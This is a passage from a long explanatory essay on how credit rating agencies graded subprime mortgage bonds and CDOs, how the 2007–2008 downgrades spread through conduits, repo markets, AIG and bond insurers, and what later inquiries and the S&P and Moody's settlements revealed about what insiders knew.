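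A stricter agency could not count on investors to support it, either. Investors benefit from accurate grades when they are choosing bonds, but once they own a bond, they lose money if the agency downgrades it. In October 2007 Moody's chief credit officer wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers wanted high grades and investors did not want downgrades.

S&P and Moody's both raised their subprime requirements in 2006, so competition did not make tightening impossible. But the figures from Ashcraft and colleagues show that the agencies raised them too little to keep up with the worsening loans.

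### What the SEC could not do

A regulator could have required every agency to tighten its standards at once, so that none lost business by going first. Congress ruled this out in the *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006*, which became law on 29 September that year. The act barred the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. The SEC could punish an agency for breaking its own published procedures or for lacking the resources to produce ratings "with integrity", but it could not make an agency replace a bad method that the agency followed faithfully.

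Congress was responding mainly to an earlier failure, the agencies' slowness to warn investors about Enron and WorldCom, two large companies that went bankrupt after accounting scandals. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (2006), in its report on the bill, called the leading agencies "virtually unregulated" and complained that their ratings lagged behind the markets. The bill's main remedies were disclosure, accountability and more competition. Competition was a doubtful remedy as long as issuers, rather than investors, chose the agencies.

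There was a reasonable argument for not regulating rating methods. If the SEC had approved a formula, investors might have trusted its results even more, and any mistake in it might have spread to every agency. The act also barred agencies from implying that the government had endorsed them, which suggests that Congress was wary of official approval.

*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) puts the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes of the agencies' failure. The banking committee could find only one comprehensive SEC inspection of the agencies since 1975, which followed Enron, and the agencies had been slow to hand over documents. The 2006 act cannot explain why nobody intervened in 2004 or 2005, because it had not yet been passed, but it left this gap in oversight in place just as the bad loans were beginning to show.

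### Betting against the bonds

Investors who thought a bond's grade was too high could refuse to buy it, but that did little to lower its price if others were eager to buy. To profit from their doubts, they had to bet against the bond. Investors usually bet against a share by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less. Mortgage tranches were difficult to borrow because they were small and varied, and many owners held them for years.

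Investors could also bet against bonds by buying a credit default swap. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named bond defaults. At a premium of 2% a year, a bet against $100 million of bonds costs $2 million a year, so an investor who buys protection three years before the bonds default pays $6 million while waiting. Refinancing made that wait longer. The Morgan Stanley traders who bet against BBB bonds took on their disastrous AAA exposure to cover premiums like these.

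In January 2006 the data firm Markit launched the ABX, a set of indices that made such bets easier and gave the market a public price. Each index tracked the cost of swaps on 20 recent subprime deals, with separate versions for AAA, AA, A, BBB and BBB− bonds. A new index started at 100 and fell as protection became more expensive. The *Early 2007* chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report dates the first clear drop to November 2006, after Moody's and S&P put parts of one deal on watch for a possible downgrade. The ABX fell further in December, when two subprime lenders closed.

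On 27 February 2007, the BBB index for bonds issued in the second half of 2006 was 67.13. A buyer of protection on $1 million of those bonds had to pay about $329,000 up front, on top of the regular premium. Moody's did not begin large-scale downgrades of 2006 Baa bonds until October, almost eight months later. The AAA indices fell sharply in August and November 2007, but Moody's made few Aaa downgrades before mid-2008.

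The agencies had some reason not to follow the index from day to day. It covered only 20 deals, its price also depended on investors' appetite for risk, and the BBB− version partly recovered in March 2007. Still, a price of 67 for bonds rated investment grade was a strong reason to recheck their ratings.

### How doubters supplied new CDOs

Every buyer of protection needs a seller, and a synthetic CDO could be one. It sold swaps on mortgage bonds instead of buying the bonds, and used the premiums to pay its investors, who were in effect insuring the bonds. A synthetic CDO could be created without the new home loans that an ordinary CDO needed before it could buy more BBB bonds, as long as someone wanted to bet against bonds that already existed.

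More doubters could therefore lead to more AAA securities instead of fewer. The bets could also multiply the losses from a single bond. If five synthetic CDOs each sold protection on the same $10 million bond, its default would cost their investors up to $50 million, and the buyers of protection would gain the same amount. Synthetic CDOs did not directly fund new mortgages, so they added more to the eventual losses than to the housing boom.

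Goldman Sachs decided to cut its subprime exposure in December 2006, after the index fell and the bank's mortgage desk lost money for days in a row. Fabrice Tourre, a vice president there, advised colleagues to focus on "buy and hold rating-based buyers", because sophisticated hedge funds would want to be on the same side of the trade as Goldman. The bank kept creating and selling CDOs, including synthetic ones, until August 2007. Its president, Gary Cohn, later denied that it had bet against its clients and said it had lost money on residential mortgages overall. Whatever Goldman intended, Tourre's advice shows how a high grade could attract buyers to take the other side of a sceptic's bet.

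Falling ABX prices were also slow to affect the values in investors' accounts. Many mortgage securities rarely traded, so funds valued them by asking dealers for quotes, and those quotes did not begin to reflect the fall in the ABX until about April 2007. Banks' capital requirements still depended on the grades, regardless of ABX prices.

Moody's kept giving top grades after the first mass downgrade, on 10 July 2007. It rated another $119 billion of RMBS and gave Aaa to 90% of it, the same share as from 2000 to 2007. It also rated another $51 billion of CDOs and gave Aaa to 88% of it. A pool of good mortgages can support a high Aaa share, but by the middle of 2009 Moody's had downgraded virtually all the Aaa and Baa RMBS tranches from the second half of 2007.

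### Was a gentle correction possible?

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argued in 2011 that the agencies could have acted on the warnings from 2005 onwards by grading more strictly, requiring more credit support and downgrading earlier. It thought this might have been a way of "gradually letting the air out of the housing bubble". This is plausible because requiring more credit support shrinks the AAA slice, which makes the pool less profitable and gives lenders less reason to make loans for the next one. An earlier correction would also have involved fewer bad loans, since the subprime share of mortgage lending grew fivefold between 2001 and 2006.

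Many borrowers needed a new loan to repay the last one. Stricter grades in 2005 would have made refinancing harder, and some of the defaults that refinancing had hidden would have appeared then. Delinquencies climbed in late 2006, when house prices had barely begun to fall, which suggests that even a mild slowdown would have caused harm.

Downgrades were also hard to make gradual. A bank needed five times as much capital to hold a bond cut from AA to BBB, and some investors had to sell bonds that lost their investment grade. CDOs made downgrades larger, because a modest change in the underlying bonds could lower a CDO tranche's rating by ten notches or more. The bonds that Moody's downgraded on 10 July 2007 were worth about $5 billion, or 1.3% of first-lien subprime RMBS from 2006, and all but one were originally rated Baa or below. The announcement still shocked the market, because investors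 realised that the same methods had produced thousands of other grades. S&P's fear of disruption was therefore reasonable, although waiting allowed the number of doubtful bonds to grow.

These objections apply much more strongly to cutting old grades than to being strict with new ones. Tougher standards for new deals in 2004 would have slowed the supply of risky loans while rising house prices still gave many borrowers time to sell or refinance, and they would not have forced any bank to sell a bond it already owned. By late 2006 that chance had mostly gone, and the agencies had to choose between a painful correction then and a larger one later.

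## July 2007 to 2008: how the downgrades spread through the financial system

The correction began on 10 July 2007. That morning S&P put 612 subprime mortgage tranches on watch for a possible downgrade, and in the afternoon Moody's downgraded 399. On 11 July Moody's put 184 CDO tranches on watch, and on 12 July S&P downgraded 498 of its 612, including eight rated AAA. National house prices were then only about 4% below their peak.

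Over the next two years, the downgrades spread to higher-rated securities. Among securities issued in 2006, Moody's had downgraded more than 90% of the Baa mortgage bonds by mid-2008, more than 90% of the Aaa CDO tranches by the end of 2008, and about 80% of the Aaa mortgage bonds by mid-2009. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff counted $2.5 trillion of RMBS and $564 billion of CDOs downgraded by June 2010. Those amounts equal more than half of the RMBS and about three-quarters of the CDOs that Moody's had rated between 2000 and 2007.

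The cuts were also unusually deep. Moody's downgraded structured securities by an average of 5.6 notches in 2008, whereas corporate bond grades had moved by an average of 1.8 notches during the recession and bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002. A five-notch cut takes a security from Aaa to A2, where Moody's benchmark expected loss is about 160 times as high.

Downgrades caused damage because of how firms had used the ratings, not by directly taking money from bondholders. A downgraded bond still paid as long as enough households paid their mortgages. But banks had based their capital on the ratings and borrowed against the rated bonds, and many contracts required cash payments if a rating fell.

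### Why banks held so many AAA tranches

Many banks kept or bought AAA tranches even though securitisation was supposed to move mortgage risk out of the banks, partly because the rules required so little capital against them. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes how banks then cut even that small requirement by about nine-tenths.

Banks set up conduits, separate companies that borrowed money for 30 days or less to buy assets lasting three to five years. Most held highly rated assets. Conduits borrowed by selling asset-backed commercial paper, mainly to money-market funds, and repaid each batch by selling another. To reassure the funds, the bank usually promised to repay them itself if its conduit could not.

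The most common promise was a "liquidity guarantee", which applied unless the conduit's assets had already defaulted. For rated assets, banks usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade. An agency would normally cut a AAA bond in several steps, and half of the outstanding paper was due in less than a month, so the funds could expect to get their money back long before the guarantee lapsed. The bank carried almost all the risk, but its regulator counted only 10% of the guaranteed amount when setting capital requirements. Under this rule, the $8 million of capital needed to hold $500 million of AAA bonds was enough to guarantee a conduit holding $5 billion of them. American banks also faced a limit on total leverage, though it did not always cover conduits.

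Banks seem to have sponsored conduits in large part to save capital. The market stopped growing in 2001, when American regulators considered a higher capital charge, and started growing again after they settled on the 10% rule in July 2004. Banks based in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the saving, sponsored no conduits.

By January 2007 Citigroup's conduits had $92.7 billion of commercial paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's core capital of $90.9 billion. Conduits also exposed foreign banks to American credit risk. Rhineland Funding, which the German bank IKB sponsored, had borrowed $16.7 billion. Almost all its assets were CDOs and similar securities, mainly American and rated AAA.

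Gorton (2010), in *Questions and Answers about the Financial Crisis*, a paper for the inquiry commission, writes that banks also held such bonds because they needed collateral for their own short-term borrowing. Both explanations can be true, and in both the AAA grade made the bonds useful to banks that held very little capital against them.

### August 2007: the money funds stop lending

On 9 August 2007, 30 days after the first mass downgrade, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held mortgage securities. The bank said it had become "impossible to value certain assets fairly regardless of their quality or credit rating".

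Before the announcement, conduits paid about 0.1 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target rate to borrow overnight. Within a day, they were paying 1.5 points above it. Fund managers began a run on the conduits, much like a bank run, by declining to renew their loans, and asset-backed commercial paper outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. The fund managers who did renew lent for shorter periods.

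The funds got most of their money back. Acharya and colleagues found that the conduits that defaulted through the end of 2008 accounted for only 2.5% of the paper outstanding before the run. Investors with liquidity guarantees lost nothing. The banks took the losses because they had to repay the funds in full for assets that were now worth less. If those assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion.

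Conduits with weaker guarantees had more trouble borrowing once the run began, which suggests that investors had stopped relying on the AAA assets and were looking at the bank that guaranteed each conduit. Investors therefore needed to know which banks were sound.

### How a small fall in value can ruin a bank

Suppose a bank has $30 billion of assets, $1 billion of capital and $29 billion of debt. The table shows what happens if its assets fall in value, and how much the bank would have to sell, at the new prices, to get back to $30 of assets for each dollar of capital.

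| Fall in asset value | Assets left | Capital left | Assets per dollar of capital | Sales needed to return to 30 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $29.7 billion | $700 million | $42 | $8.7 billion |
| 2% | $29.4 billion | $400 million | $74 | $17.4 billion |
| 3% | $29.1 billion | $100 million | $291 | $26.1 billion |

A 3% fall in the value of the bank's assets uses up nine-tenths of its capital, and a fall of about 3.3% uses up all of it. If AAA CDO tranches make up a tenth of the assets and their price drops by 30%, that alone is a 3% loss. The bank may have to sell assets long before its losses get that large. To restore its capital ratio after a 1% loss, it must sell 29% of its remaining assets, and if other banks are selling the same things, prices will fall again.

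The losses were spread very unevenly. By the autumn of 2008, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, Citigroup had written down its CDOs of asset-backed securities by $34.1 billion, AIG by $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch by $26.1 billion. (A write-down reduces the value a firm gives an asset in its accounts.) Citigroup's write-down equalled more than a third of its core capital at the start of 2007. JP Morgan Chase wrote down $1.3 billion. Worldwide, these CDOs accounted for $218 billion of the $520 billion that financial firms had written down by January 2009, although banks had issued far fewer CDOs than mortgage bonds.

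Some of those write-downs reflected prices depressed by panic rather than expected defaults. But most of the 2006 AAA CDO tranches eventually missed payments, so a large part of the losses was real.

### Haircuts on borrowed money

The large American investment banks also funded about half of their assets through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards, often the next day, for slightly more. The bond is collateral, which the lender can sell if the bank fails. If a lender gives $80 for a bond worth $100, the haircut is 20%, and the bank must find the other $20 elsewhere.

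*Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) reports average haircuts on trades between dealers, which show how quickly lenders lost confidence in some kinds of collateral.

| Collateral | First half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, AA to AAA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Bonds backed by car, credit-card and student loans, A to AAA | 0% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
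| Residential and commercial mortgage bonds, AA to AAA | 0% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| CDOs, AA to AAA | 0% | 8.3% | 53.5% |
| All subprime bonds, and others without a market price | 0% | 7.7% | 68.0% |

If the bank in the earlier example funds half of its assets with repos, a 10% haircut leaves it $1.5 billion short of cash, more than its entire capital. It still owns the bonds, so it has not lost that money, but it must sell something or find another lender by the next morning. In Gorton and Metrick's illustration for the whole system, an average haircut of 20% in a $10 trillion repo market would leave banks $2 trillion short. Their haircut index, which gives equal weight to each kind of structured collateral and corporate bond, reached nearly 50% in late 2008.

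This illustration probably makes the run look too large. Nobody knew the size of the repo market, and the index does not account for how much borrowing each kind of collateral supported. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, measured how much money-market funds and securities lenders, two of the main sources of cash, lent. Between the second quarters of 2007 and 2009, their repo lending against privately issued asset-backed securities fell by $182 billion. Asset-backed commercial paper fell by $662 billion over the same period. It also began falling earlier, since repo lending against the privately issued securities kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

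So the run on conduits seems to have cut off more funding overall, but repo still mattered a great deal to a few firms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that the contraction in repo was concentrated at dealers including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. Their data also exclude lending between dealers, where haircuts rose sharply.

### AIG and the contracts that called for cash

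The insurance company AIG had sold credit default swaps on the safest tranches of CDOs, promising to cover losses that it thought would never come. It used its own models to decide how much of this risk to take, rather than relying only on the agencies' ratings. But its contracts required it to hand over collateral after certain downgrades, even if no payment had been missed. AIG could therefore suddenly need billions of dollars in cash for swaps that had seemed to require none for years.

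AIG had a second, less famous problem in its life insurance companies, which lent out bonds they owned in return for cash. AIG invested much of that cash in mortgage securities and CDOs. Borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash back, but the mortgage securities became hard to sell. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, put the eventual losses at more than $30 billion on the CDO insurance and at least $21 billion on these investments.

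By 16 September 2008, AIG had posted $22.4 billion of collateral on the CDO swaps, and its losses from the two activities together were about $50 billion. That day the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion in exchange for a 79.9% stake. AIG had maintained that its securities were "money-good", meaning that they would eventually pay in full. McDonald and Paulson reject this claim because the securities later suffered write-downs. AIG was both short of cash and losing money on its investments, so a loan alone would not have solved all its problems.

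### How bond insurers passed on a downgrade

Ambac and MBIA sold guarantees on bonds. A city with an A grade could sell its bonds as AAA by paying a AAA insurer to guarantee them. The bonds' grade then depended on the insurer's. Both insurers had also guaranteed billions of dollars of subprime RMBS and CDOs.

In December 2007, S&P reaffirmed both insurers' AAA grades, though with a negative outlook. It cited, among other reasons, the quality of the CDOs they had insured, which it judged partly from the CDOs' own AAA grades. S&P was therefore using some of its grades to justify others, five months after it had begun downgrading the mortgage bonds underlying the CDOs. The agencies did not begin to act decisively on the insurers until January 2008.

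Once an insurer lost its AAA grade, so did bonds that had depended on its guarantee, including bonds that had nothing to do with mortgages. Banks that held them might need more capital, and money-market funds limited to highly rated assets might have to sell. The insurer itself also needed cash. Contract terms linked to its grade left MBIA liable for $2.9 billion in termination payments and $4.5 billion in collateral. (The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff date this to January 2008, but the MBIA announcement they cite followed a Moody's downgrade that June.)

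### Selling the good bonds

A bank that needs cash quickly may not want to sell its worst assets, because nobody will pay a decent price for them. Gorton argues that banks sold their best ones instead, including Aaa corporate bonds. These normally sell for more than Aa bonds, but during the crisis so many firms sold them at once that at times they sold for less. Fear of default does not easily explain this reversal, since the Aaa bonds were safer. A bank that had paid $100 for such a bond and had to sell it for $90 lost $10, even if the issuer was financially healthy.

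Investors also demanded higher returns on bonds backed by other kinds of consumer debt. In the first half of 2007, AAA bonds backed by credit-card debt paid slightly less than LIBOR, the rate at which banks lend to one another. At the worst point of the crisis, they paid 5.5 percentage points more than LIBOR. Lenders who had relied on selling such bonds to fund new credit cards or car loans had to pay much more to raise money, if they could raise it at all.

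The market for new structured securities had almost closed by then. Worldwide CDO issuance fell from $503 billion in 2007 to $53 billion in 2008. Without CDOs to buy the lower mortgage tranches, lenders found it very hard to fund new subprime loans.

### Was it a bank panic?

*Slapped in the Face by the Invisible Hand* (Gorton, 2009) describes these events as a wholesale banking panic, in which companies and funds, rather than households, withdrew their money. On this view, fear about who held the bad assets did more harm than the losses on those assets. Gorton compares subprime debt to a small amount of beef contaminated with E. coli. If nobody knows which packages are contaminated, people may stop buying beef altogether, and restaurants that never served contaminated beef can go bankrupt.

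His case rests partly on size and timing. About $1.2 trillion of subprime securities were outstanding in 2007, compared with roughly $20 trillion of assets in the traditional and new banking systems combined. The cost of insuring BBB subprime bonds more than quadrupled in the first half of 2007, but the extra interest banks charged each other for the risk of three-month loans stayed near 0.08 percentage points. It jumped only in August, and reached 3.64 points in October 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed. Gorton and Metrick found that prices of bonds unconnected to housing followed this measure of fear about banks more closely than they followed subprime prices, though they describe this only as a correlation.

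The argument from size is the weaker one because losses have to be compared with capital, not total assets. At Citigroup's ratio of assets to capital, about 20 to 1, $20 trillion of assets would be backed by $1 trillion of capital, and write-downs had reached half that amount by January 2009. CDOs and swaps had also concentrated losses at a few firms that many others did business with. The argument from timing is stronger, but the ratings may partly explain the delay until August, since they had kept many subprime losses out of banks' accounts and capital requirements until the agencies started cutting them.

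*Financial Crisis Primer* (2010), by the inquiry commission's minority members, describes a financial panic that began with highly correlated mortgage losses at large firms. This middle position fits the evidence well. AIG, for example, faced a rush of demands for cash and had also made very bad investments.

Even if the panic did most of the harm, the wrong grades mattered, because a panic of this kind needs a large stock of debt that people have been accepting without checking. *Haircuts* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010) describes trillions of dollars changing hands "without extensive due diligence". Such lending works only while lenders believe there is nothing about the collateral worth finding out, and a AAA grade gave them a convenient reason to believe it. The grade also brought mortgage risk to the lenders most likely to run. A money-market fund would not knowingly have made month-to-month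 loans against a pool of BBB mortgage bonds, but it would finance a conduit that held AAA tranches made from those bonds.

In Partnoy's comparison with meat grading, buyers need the stamp whether or not they trust it. In Gorton's E. coli case, good and bad packages also carry the same stamp, so buyers who stop trusting it have no quick way to pick out the good ones. If this happened with AAA, lenders should have become more wary of other structured bonds than of corporate bonds with similar grades. Haircuts in 2008 were consistent with this, at 9.5% on bonds backed by consumer loans and 0.9% on corporate bonds. Distrust of the grades may not be the only reason, because the consumer-loan bonds may also have been harder to sell quickly.

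The agencies' ratings of the financial firms themselves were no better at showing lenders which to avoid. Moody's rated Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and AIG A2, well within investment grade, just before Lehman's bankruptcy, Merrill's sale and AIG's rescue. Investors had been pricing insurance on Lehman's debt as if the debt were junk since July 2007. The agencies may have assumed that the government would rescue such firms, and it did help most of them. Of the large firms the commission's staff examined, only Lehman defaulted on its debts. A lender deciding in September 2008 whether to renew an overnight loan had to guess which firms the government would save.

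## 2008 to 2017: what investigators found about who knew

After the bonds failed, investigators could search the agencies' internal messages for evidence that anyone had known the ratings were wrong. If bankers or agency managers had knowingly sold false ratings as part of a larger plan, the crisis would be a huge fraud and a poor example of unintended harm.

There are at least four possible explanations. Each leads to different expectations about what insiders said in private and did with their own money.

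| Explanation | What insiders would say in private | What they would do with their own money |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing fraud | That particular grades were false, before the bonds failed | Get out of housing, or bet against it |
| Motivated reasoning | Technical arguments mixed with business ones, usually ending at the convenient answer | Stay invested |
| Blind selection | Little about safety, and a lot about which deals were selling | Nothing unusual |
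| Honest error about house prices | That a national fall would be terrible but was unlikely | Buy houses and keep mortgage investments |

More than one of these can be true, even of the same person. It also matters what each person knew. An analyst could know that lenders had become careless without knowing that any particular grade was wrong, or know that a grade was wrong without expecting a crisis.

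### Three official inquiries

The SEC's staff examined Moody's, S&P and Fitch and published a summary in July 2008. The SEC said the examiners found shortcomings in the rating process at every firm and that all three agreed to reforms. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, described poor work rather than fraud. He said the firms had disclosed too little, lacked policies for managing the rating process, gave too little attention to conflicts of interest and often cut corners when they were short of staff.

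The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used Moody's as its case study in its January 2011 report. The commission concluded that the agencies' ratings "helped the market soar" and that their downgrades "wreaked havoc across markets and firms" (quoted in Breslow, 2015, *S.&P. to Pay $1.38 Billion for Once Rave Ratings of Toxic Mortgages*). It blamed Moody's failure on flawed models, pressure from paying clients, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. It also found a breakdown in ethics across the financial system, but it did not describe a plan to cause a crash.

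Six of the ten commissioners, all Democratic appointees, endorsed the report. Three Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, instead listed ten causes. One was a worldwide credit bubble, and another was failures in rating and securitisation. The fourth Republican appointee, Peter Wallison, mostly blamed government housing policy, which he thought had led to millions of risky loans. Neither explanation requires anyone at the agencies to have planned the outcome.

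In its 2011 report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that accurate ratings were against the short-term interest of both Moody's and S&P, because they might have put off investors, slowed securitisation and cut the agencies' profits. It also found that analysts at both firms had been aware of the growing risks in mortgage lending. This does not show that they knew AAA bonds would fail, and the subcommittee's findings about the agencies mainly concerned bad models, competitive pressure, too few staff and the failure to re-examine old ratings.

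### Cows and a house of cards

The SEC staff's summary included two messages that critics have quoted ever since. On 15 December 2006, an analytical manager in a CDO group told a senior analytical manager that the rating agencies kept making the CDO market a bigger monster. The manager hoped they would all be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" fell. On 5 April 2007, one analyst complained to another that the firm's model did not capture half of a deal's risk, and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Exhibits from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations identify S&P as the firm in both cases.

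The manager clearly thought the CDO market was unsound, although the email ended with a smiley face and it is hard to know how literally to take it. The analyst complained about S&P's unwillingness to refuse a deal, which former employees of both agencies also described to the Senate. Neither writer could set policy for the whole firm.

In *Structured by cows or by foxes?*, the finance professor J.R. Varma finds the fame of the cows message puzzling, because deals designed by simpletons would be the safest to rate. They would be closer to a random sample, which statistical models handle well. The hardest deals to rate are the ones that "cunning foxes" put together. That description fits the bankers who chose loans and tranche sizes with the rating model in mind.

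Other messages in the exhibits give mixed evidence about what staff knew. In September 2006 an S&P employee responded to an article about nightmare mortgages that another banking crisis might be looming, and in October another expected things to get "mighty ugly next year". But in January 2007 somebody at S&P asked colleagues for "a crash course" on the hidden risks in CDOs of mortgage bonds, which a participant in a fraud would be unlikely to do. An August 2006 email complained of people so beholden to the biggest issuers that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome" and mistook it for serving customers, which is close to a textbook description of motivated reasoning.

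In July 2007, an S&P employee predicted that if the company ever collapsed like Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, the cause would be arrogance. The employee said that greed played little part in the company's motivations and that they had never seen a more ethical organisation. These messages are good evidence that some employees were worried, but not a reliable way to estimate how many.

### What S&P acknowledged in 2015

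The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 under a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting federally insured banks. The NZ Herald points out that S&P was the only agency it sued, although S&P's competitors had given top grades to similar bonds. In February 2015 S&P settled for $1.375 billion, with half going to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. WUNC's *S&P Pays Nearly $1.38B To Settle Mortgage Crisis Claims* (2015) reports that S&P's parent company also agreed to pay $125 million to California's public pension fund.

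The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which S&P agreed to, describes decisions inside the firm much more fully than the emails do. In 2004, the head of S&P's global CDO group set commercial goals for an update to its rating model, CDO Evaluator. He wanted ratings for investment-grade deals to improve by two or three notches so that S&P could gain market share in synthetic CDOs. He wanted little change for deals with weaker assets, where a stricter model could lose S&P business. He resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because he thought they would hurt market share. He also had his group test a more favourable table of default rates with customers, though S&P never adopted it.

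S&P planned to release the new version after 11 July 2005. That month, an investment bank said the update would end S&P's advantage on CDOs with lower-rated assets. A managing director then reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release. The delay therefore had another reason besides the unresolved question of how to treat old deals.

The 2007 events come closer to knowing deception. On 11 January, the group that monitored existing mortgage bonds discussed a deflating housing bubble. According to the minutes, bonds rated A and below were in trouble in 80% of deals. On 7 February, the group's staff recommended putting lower tranches from about 30 deals on public watch for a downgrade, and tranches from about 20 more on an internal list. Five days later, a committee that included people who rated new bonds put 18 tranches from only 11 deals on watch.

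The head of the monitoring group wrote immediately afterwards that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives would not let her downgrade as she wanted because they feared for the ratings business. Another manager said he had been told that the executive in charge of structured finance, who was not on the analytical side of the firm, had decided on only "incremental downgrades".

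By 11 June, analysts had rerun all 18,000 of S&P's subprime ratings since 1996. For tranches rated BBB or lower, severely delinquent loans exceeded the available credit support on average. On 27 June, a senior analyst estimated that losses on 2006 deals could pass 25%, and the head of monitoring said that S&P could see defaults even at AA and AAA. Two days later, S&P decided to speed up the changes that led to the mass downgrades in July.

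From 7 February to 10 July, S&P kept issuing and confirming ratings on CDOs full of subprime bonds without adjusting its CDO criteria for the downgrades its analysts expected. S&P had promised the public that business relationships would not affect its ratings. By late June, at least some senior people knew that the ratings going into the CDO model were about to change. This is strong evidence that people at S&P knew, but it concerns the last few months of the boom, when most of the bad bonds already existed.

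The Justice Department went further than the statement when it announced the deal, quoting one of its prosecutors as saying that S&P had admitted facts that made clear "its own unlawful role in the financial crisis". S&P's parent company replied that the settlement contained no findings of violations of law. The settlement did not need court approval, so no judge ruled on whether the admitted facts amounted to fraud.

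### What Moody's acknowledged in 2017

Moody's agreed in January 2017 to pay $863,791,823 to the federal government, 21 states and the District of Columbia. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on Moody's deals more with a standard that Moody's changed without telling the market than with ignored warnings.

In March 2004, an internal memo warned that Moody's might not be able to compete in synthetic CDOs with its published expected-loss target for Aaa. In April, a committee allowed analysts to use the geometric mean of the targets for Aaa and Aa1, the next grade down. The five-year targets were 0.0016% and 0.0171%, so the new limit was √(0.0016% × 0.0171%), or about 0.0052%. This raised the permitted expected loss on a $1 million bond from $16 to $52.

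Moody's had a technical argument for the change. In its minutes, the committee called the Aaa target "extraordinarily conservative" compared with the default record of Aaa companies. But it also called the target "a serious business issue for synthetics" and recorded that Moody's would make no formal announcement. By 2005 Moody's had extended the looser limit to ordinary CDOs. In May 2006 it let its structured finance groups choose between that limit and the arithmetic mean of the two targets, which would allow a loss of about $94 per million. Many bankers knew about the change, but Moody's never published it for investors.

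In May 2007, Moody's analysts who rated CDOs made of other CDOs began assuming a higher chance of default for the Aaa tranches inside them, because they knew Moody's had rated those tranches to the looser limit. Moody's did not warn investors who held the same tranches. It dropped the looser limit in November 2008, again without telling the public.

Moody's departure from its published table would be hard to call an honest mistake about house prices, but it made a difference of only about half a notch and did far less damage than the models' other errors. If Moody's had followed the table exactly, nearly all the tranches that later failed would probably still have looked safe. In August 2007, a Moody's employee circulated a forecast by UBS analysts for 111 CDOs of lower-rated mortgage bonds, a sample the analysts themselves called skewed. They expected losses of about 1% on the senior AAA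 tranches.

The statement also corrects the inquiry commission staff's reconstruction of how Moody's graded mortgage bonds. In 2001 Moody's stopped calculating expected losses for mortgage tranches below Aaa and used a simple tool instead, designed to reproduce the grades the old calculation would have given. The tool assumed that to earn B2, a low speculative grade, a tranche needed credit support equal to the pool's expected loss. A January 2007 memo said that treating these two amounts as equal was "NOT correct", and advised staff to avoid doing so because the topic was sensitive.

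In October 2006, managers decided to examine the tool more closely. Their stated goal, set before the analysis, was to confirm an expected-loss method while changing credit support as little as possible. A year later, a senior manager wrote that a first check had found Moody's ratings "4 notches off".

### The agencies' defence

Moody's (2017) said it stood behind the integrity of its ratings and methods and had settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of more litigation. It admitted no liability. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* records that there had been no trial or final ruling on the merits. The agreement left open criminal liability and claims against individuals, but prosecutors never brought criminal charges against either agency.

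S&P had defended itself more aggressively. It accused the government of suing in revenge for S&P's 2011 downgrade of American government debt, but withdrew that claim in the settlement after acknowledging that the documents it had received did not support the accusation. S&P also argued in court that its promises of independence and objectivity were "puffery", meaning sales talk too vague for an investor to rely on. Judge David Carter rejected that argument in July 2013 and let the case continue.

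The agencies' best defence was that they had used the same mortgage data as everyone else and that hardly anyone, including government officials, had expected house prices to fall so far. This defence is strong for the grades of 2004 and 2005, but it does not explain why Moody's kept its looser standard from investors, or why S&P kept grading CDOs as if it expected no downgrades.

### Did the agencies believe their own grades?

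The law professor Claire Hill argues in *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?* that the agencies mostly fooled themselves, or "drank the Kool-Aid". They came to believe that clever structures could produce many safe bonds with only a thin cushion against losses, and the good record of earlier mortgage deals seemed to confirm it. In her view, being paid by issuers gave the agencies a "can do" attitude to reaching the rating the client wanted, but did not usually make them issue ratings they thought were false.

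Hill argues against the theory that agencies simply sold high grades. Companies also pay for ratings of their debt, yet only 6.2% of investment-grade corporate debt had the top rating in 2001, down from 25% in 1979. Investors often insisted on a grade from one particular agency, which then had little reason to inflate it. And if an agency became known for selling grades, its grades should soon lose their value.

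The last argument is weaker than it looks. If Partnoy is right about the regulatory license, investors had to keep using ratings even after they stopped trusting them. An employee may also care more about this year's bonus than about the firm's reputation in ten years, which was the joke in the house-of-cards email. The comparison with companies is also easy to answer, because a banker can redesign a mortgage pool much more easily than a company can redesign itself.

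In some of Hill's own examples, belief and deceit are hard to tell apart. In 2001, Raiter of S&P asked for data on the individual loans behind a CDO called Pinstripe. A managing director, Richard Gugliada, called the request "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE" and told him to produce a credit estimate anyway. Gugliada may well have believed the grade was sound, but he refused to let Raiter check it.

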